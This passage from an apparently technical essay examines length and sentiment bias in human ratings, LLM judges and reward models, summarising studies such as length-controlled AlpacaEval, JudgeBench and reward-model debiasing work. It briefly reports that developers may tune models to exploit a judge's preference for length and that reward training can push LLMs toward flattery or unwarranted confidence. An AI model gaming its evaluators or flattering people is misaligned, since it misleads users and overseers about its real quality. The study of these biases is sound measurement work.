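Most studies will have only ratings and lengths. Their authors should report the comparison between models both with and without the adjustment.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports ten models' scores on 1,217 open-ended clinical scenarios with and without a length adjustment, though medical answers are not explanations in the narrow sense. The adjustment has two sensible safeguards. The researchers don't let the length coefficient fall below zero, so the adjustment can never raise an answer's score for being long. An answer with a safety-critical error also keeps its score of zero, however short it is.

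When the two results differ, some algebra helps to interpret them. Call the lead that a model would have if raters rewarded content but not length itself its deserved lead. The regression's length coefficient is the sum of a halo effect and a content effect, both per doubling. Then, for the model that writes more,

unadjusted lead = deserved lead + (halo effect × length gap)

adjusted lead = deserved lead − (content effect × length gap)

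If neither effect is negative, and each is the same for both models at every length, the deserved lead is between the unadjusted and adjusted leads. In the film example, B led by 0.24 before the adjustment and by nothing after it. If the halo made up a quarter of the length coefficient, B's deserved lead would be 0.18.

If the same model leads in both results, it is the better one under these assumptions, and only the size of its lead is uncertain. That lead can be small. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used automatic judges on chatbot replies, and its new training method's score on hard prompts fell from 20.40 to 17.30 after length control. The method still ranked first, but the next two scored 16.93 and 16.60.

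If adjusting for length reverses the ranking of two models, which one is better depends on how much of the length coefficient is halo. In the earlier example, the 180-word model led the 60-word model by 0.22 before the adjustment and trailed it by 0.10 after, a change of 0.32. Since 0.22/0.32 is about 0.69, the 180-word model is better unless halo makes up more than about 69% of the coefficient. In that example the coefficient was all halo, so the 60-word model was better. If a padding experiment had put the halo at a quarter of the coefficient, the 180-word model's corrected lead would have been about 0.14.

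Researchers can report that break-even share even without a padding experiment, and readers can judge whether it is plausible. Both results also need a margin of error, because a lead that reverses within that margin may be a tie.

If extra words tend to make explanations worse, the content effect is negative and the deserved lead can fall outside the range, because both results make the wordier model look better than it should. Raters may also miss false statements in the extra text, as could easily happen with the errors in GPT-4's long programming explanations. Adjusting for length will not find those errors, so someone also has to check the explanations for accuracy.

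## Automatic judges that share the raters' preference for length

Collecting human ratings is slow and expensive, so researchers often have an LLM score the texts instead. They usually justify this automatic judge by reporting how well its scores agree with people's. But if people and the judge both favour longer texts, that shared preference will raise their agreement, even if neither can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

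*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defends automatic judges on the grounds that they agree with people. It also gives an early account of their "verbosity bias", a tendency to favour longer answers even when these are less clear or accurate than shorter ones.

### The judges in the film study

Wardatzky and colleagues had 14 LLMs score the film explanations on the same six statements that people rated. The LLMs' scores correlated with word count at ρ = 0.506, slightly more than people's ratings did (0.458). The LLMs also gave higher scores to texts that were harder to read, with a correlation with reading ease of −0.533, compared with −0.307 for people.

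The baseline explanations were the shortest, and both groups rated them lowest on average, people at 3.12 and the judges at 2.61. People and the judges agreed on little else. The rank correlation between their averages is 0.4 across all five prompts but −0.2 without the baseline. The other four prompts had nearly equal averages, so their order may be mostly chance.

Grok 4.1 Fast, the judge closest to people, had an average Kendall's τ of 0.409 with their ratings. Word count alone correlated with people's ratings at ρ = 0.458, which corresponds to a τ of about 0.32 if the scores are roughly normally distributed. This comparison may slightly understate Grok's advantage, because its figure seems to be an average over the six separate statements, and ratings of a single statement are noisier than an overall mean. Still, researchers should compare a judge's agreement with that of a word count,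 not with zero.

### How much agreement length can produce

Suppose that length is the only thing that influences both people and the judges. In standard units, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a simple linear model is

human rating = 0.458 × length + other influences on people

judge's score = 0.506 × length + other influences on the judge

If the other influences are unrelated to length and to each other, the correlation between ratings and scores is 0.458 × 0.506, or about 0.23. People might care about accuracy and the judge about grammar, and they would still agree to that extent. (Because ρ uses ranks, the model strictly applies to ranks of length, rating and score.)

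The partial correlation used to separate sentiment from length can also remove this shared part. It subtracts 0.23 from the observed agreement and divides the result by √((1 − 0.458²)(1 − 0.506²)), or about 0.77. An observed agreement of 0.23 would therefore fall to zero, 0.40 to 0.22, and 0.60 to 0.48.

Wardatzky and colleagues don't report the correlation between people's average ratings and the judges' average scores, so we can't do this calculation for the judges as a group. For Grok, a τ of 0.409 corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.58. If Grok's scores followed length as closely as the judges' scores did overall, its agreement with people at equal length would be about 0.45, and length would explain some but not most of the agreement.

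The partial correlation can be too low, because controlling for length also removes agreement about useful content that made an explanation longer. It can be too high, because people and automatic judges may share other irrelevant preferences, such as a preference for difficult wording.

### Checking for more than agreement

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial on using LLMs to score how appropriately language learners phrase requests, rather than to score explanations. Its simulated data have a built-in length bias. Length correlates with the human scores at 0.38 and with the LLM's scores at 0.56, enough to produce a correlation of 0.21 between the two sets of scores. None of the tutorial's consistency and agreement checks detected the bias, but a regression on length did, showing that the difference between the LLM's score and the human score grew by 0.23 scale points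 for every 9.5 extra words.

That regression only detects a preference for length beyond what people have. A judge with exactly the same preference as people would pass.

Another check is to measure the agreement between people and judges separately for short, medium and long texts. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) did this for answers to questions about code, not explanations specifically. The correlation between people's and judges' scores was 0.98 for answers under 100 words, 0.99 for those of 100 to 300 words and 0.92 for longer ones, so length can't account for much of the agreement. Some judges' scores are barely related to length. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), which also concerns answers in general, scores and length correlated at 0.15 or less. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the study's own models but did not get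 higher scores for their length.

Using several judges doesn't remove a preference they share. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) had five LLMs score 680 responses to creativity tasks, such as finding uses for a brick. Length explained 43% of the variance in Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, 36% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, 29% in GPT-5's, and about 13% in those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6. A scoring guide designed to control for length weakened the link but didn't remove it. Gemini and GPT-5 agreed most closely, with a correlation of 0.849. Under the simple model above, length alone would produce a correlation of about 0.35, so their scores must also have reflected other shared standards, good or bad.

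Consistency is even weaker evidence of a good judge than agreement is, because a judge that scored answers only by word count would be perfectly consistent. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B score 300 answers to general questions three times each. It gave the same score every time for 97.3% of them, but the correlation between its scores and people's was only 0.275.

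*JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether judges can pick the correct answer from a pair, so it doesn't rely on human preferences. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, and the correct and incorrect answers have almost the same average length (562 and 561 tokens), so a judge can't do well just by choosing the longer one. A similar test for explanations would show whether a judge recognises correct ones, but not whether it can predict how satisfied readers will be.

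*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations produced by standard explanation software rather than by an LLM. It compared GPT-5.4's scores with ratings by 48 people for four text explanations of predictions about which telephone customers would leave. The correlation was 0.693 across 32 pairs of averages, one pair for each explanation on each of eight qualities. Because this correlation pools the qualities, some of it may come from people and GPT-5.4 both giving higher marks for clarity than for actionability, whichever explanation they were scoring. Four explanations are also too few to separate the effect of length from that of their other differences.

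### Filler or a fuller answer

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to separate a judge's preference for length from its preference for completeness. The texts were answers to questions, not specifically explanations. For 50 pairs, an LLM expanded an answer without adding facts, from an average of 64 words to 178. For another 25 pairs, Soumik cut complete answers from about 485 words to about 182.

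For the expanded pairs, the table gives each judge's preference for the longer text, measured as the share of verdicts for the longer text minus the share for the shorter one. It also shows how often the judge chose the complete answer in the shortened pairs, and how often it agreed with people on a separate set of 400 pairs of chatbot answers. The combined method asks the judge to reason step by step and give marks on five criteria, and shows each pair in both orders.

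| Judge | Preference for longer: basic prompt | Preference for longer: combined method | Chose complete answer: basic prompt | Agreed with people: basic prompt | Agreed with people: combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% | 63.5% | 71.0% |
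| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% | 58.0% | 69.5% |

All five judges nearly always chose the complete answer over the shortened one. But a judge that always chose the longer text would do the same, so only the expanded pairs can reveal a length bias. In those pairs, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer text. Claude chose the shorter text only six more times than the longer one (−0.12), which could be chance, although Soumik concludes that Claude prefers concise answers.

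The expanded pairs also don't isolate the effect of filler. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was the one without the filler. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) raises the more general concern that expanding an answer may also change its fluency or style.

The combined method increased the preference for longer texts in the same four judges whose agreement with people improved. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, both measures fell slightly. One would expect this pattern if some of the improvement came from a preference for length that the judges share with people. However, five judges is a very small sample, and the changes in the two measures don't match well in size. GPT-4o's preference for length rose the most, but its agreement with people hardly changed.

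Soumik did not ask people to judge the expanded pairs, so we don't know whether they would have chosen the filler too. In a small test of formatting, however, two human readers preferred answers with headings, lists and bold text 57% of the time, while four of the five automatic judges preferred them 73% to 97% of the time.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, an early leaderboard, used an automatic judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The instructions are not specifically requests for explanations. Developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction that works much like Arena's style control. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the regression has terms for the model, the instruction and the length difference, and the corrected win rate is the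 model's average predicted chance of winning with the length difference set to zero. For example, if the model and instruction terms add up to 0.1 and the length term is 0.3, the chance of winning is 60% before the correction and 52% after.

Correcting for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's leaderboard and Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena did not yet adjust its ranking for length, so the ranking still reflected people's preference for longer replies. Because the correction brought AlpacaEval closer even to this unadjusted ranking, either the judge had probably favoured length more than people did, or developers had probably tuned some models to exploit the judge's preference.

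*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from every model, but AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. Without them, the correction has the same problem as any length adjustment for two models whose answer lengths don't overlap.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) offers a different account of why longer answers win. It divides an answer's quality into desirability, which includes trustworthiness and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which tends to grow with length. On this account, a long answer can win because it contains more information, and a correction that sets the length difference to zero may remove some of the credit for that information.

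The study measures information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable a text is given the instruction. Repetition adds little because it is predictable, but unpredictable text isn't necessarily useful. A sentence about yesterday's weather would add plenty of information mass to the *Salt Road* explanation without giving the viewer a reason to watch the film.

### What reward models learn from people

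People's preferences also affect how LLMs write. In the usual process, described in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to give the preferred answers higher scores, typically using the Bradley–Terry formula. They then train an LLM to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people favoured long answers, the LLM may learn to write them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research by Eisenstein and colleagues in which this training greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the original choices.

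In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on worked solutions to school maths problems. These solutions are explanations because they give reasons for an answer, although no person rated them. For each problem, they had an LLM write a wrong solution (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171) and a long version of the correct one (477). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is concise or long.

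As a correction, they then found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that distinguished long solutions from concise ones, and removed that component before the model calculated its score. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise: before | Concise: after | Long: before | Long: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
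| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, seemed to identify correct solutions only when they were long. After the correction, it did no better than chance at either length. The four newer models had the opposite bias and more often preferred a wrong solution when the correct one was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that was selected to remove a preference for length and overcorrected. The long versions may also have been worse written, since an LLM was prompted to make them much more verbose.

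On a broader set of answers, the newer models' scores still correlated positively with length, with pooled correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. A reward model can therefore give longer answers higher scores overall but give a solution a lower score when it is written at greater length.

A correction can also reduce the pooled correlation between length and score without reducing the correlation among answers to the same instruction. Only the second correlation matters when an LLM writes several answers to one question and the reward model picks the best. Fein and colleagues compared their method with one by Huang and colleagues that adjusts for the overall link between length and score. On answers to AlpacaEval instructions, Huang and colleagues' adjustment reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same instruction, the average size rose from 0.10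 to 0.12 with that adjustment, while Fein and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.04.

The correction had little practical benefit. When each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem, the correction raised the average share of correct choices from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models changed by 0.2 percentage points or less.

Other researchers have changed how reward models are trained. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists several methods, including balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, penalising length, and training separate scores for quality and length and then discarding the length score. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites results by Bu and colleagues for the first and last of these. Both methods weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward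 models worse at predicting people's choices. The failure rate more than doubled on questions where people favoured the longer answer, and some of those people presumably had good reasons. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that correcting length alone can push an LLM towards other habits that reward models favour, such as flattery or unwarranted confidence.

### Sentiment in reward models

Christian and colleagues studied sentiment by having ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" These answers were single words or fragments, not explanations. One model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56 and gave words for killers and massacres scores below −9.

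Positive words suit that question, so their high scores aren't evidence of a bias. However, the scores differed more among positive words than among negative ones, and a negatively framed question reversed this pattern. The reward models' response to sentiment therefore depended on how the question was framed. If the same is true of longer texts, a cheerful tone might raise the score of an explanation for a film recommendation but not of one for a failing grade.

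*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also tests for sentiment bias, again in answers generally. The test changes the emotional tone of an answer while trying to keep its quality the same, then checks whether the judge changes its verdict. To prevent length from affecting the result, the researchers started only from pairs in which the rejected answer was at most twice as long as the preferred one. Length could still have a sizeable effect within that limit, since doubling a text was enough to matter in several of the human studies.

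*BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on 1,000 pairs of Arena replies in which people chose the shorter or less heavily formatted reply. A reward model that simply favours longer replies will do badly on the length pairs, but one that always favours the shorter reply will do very well. To catch the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found, researchers would also need pairs in which people rightly preferred the longer reply.
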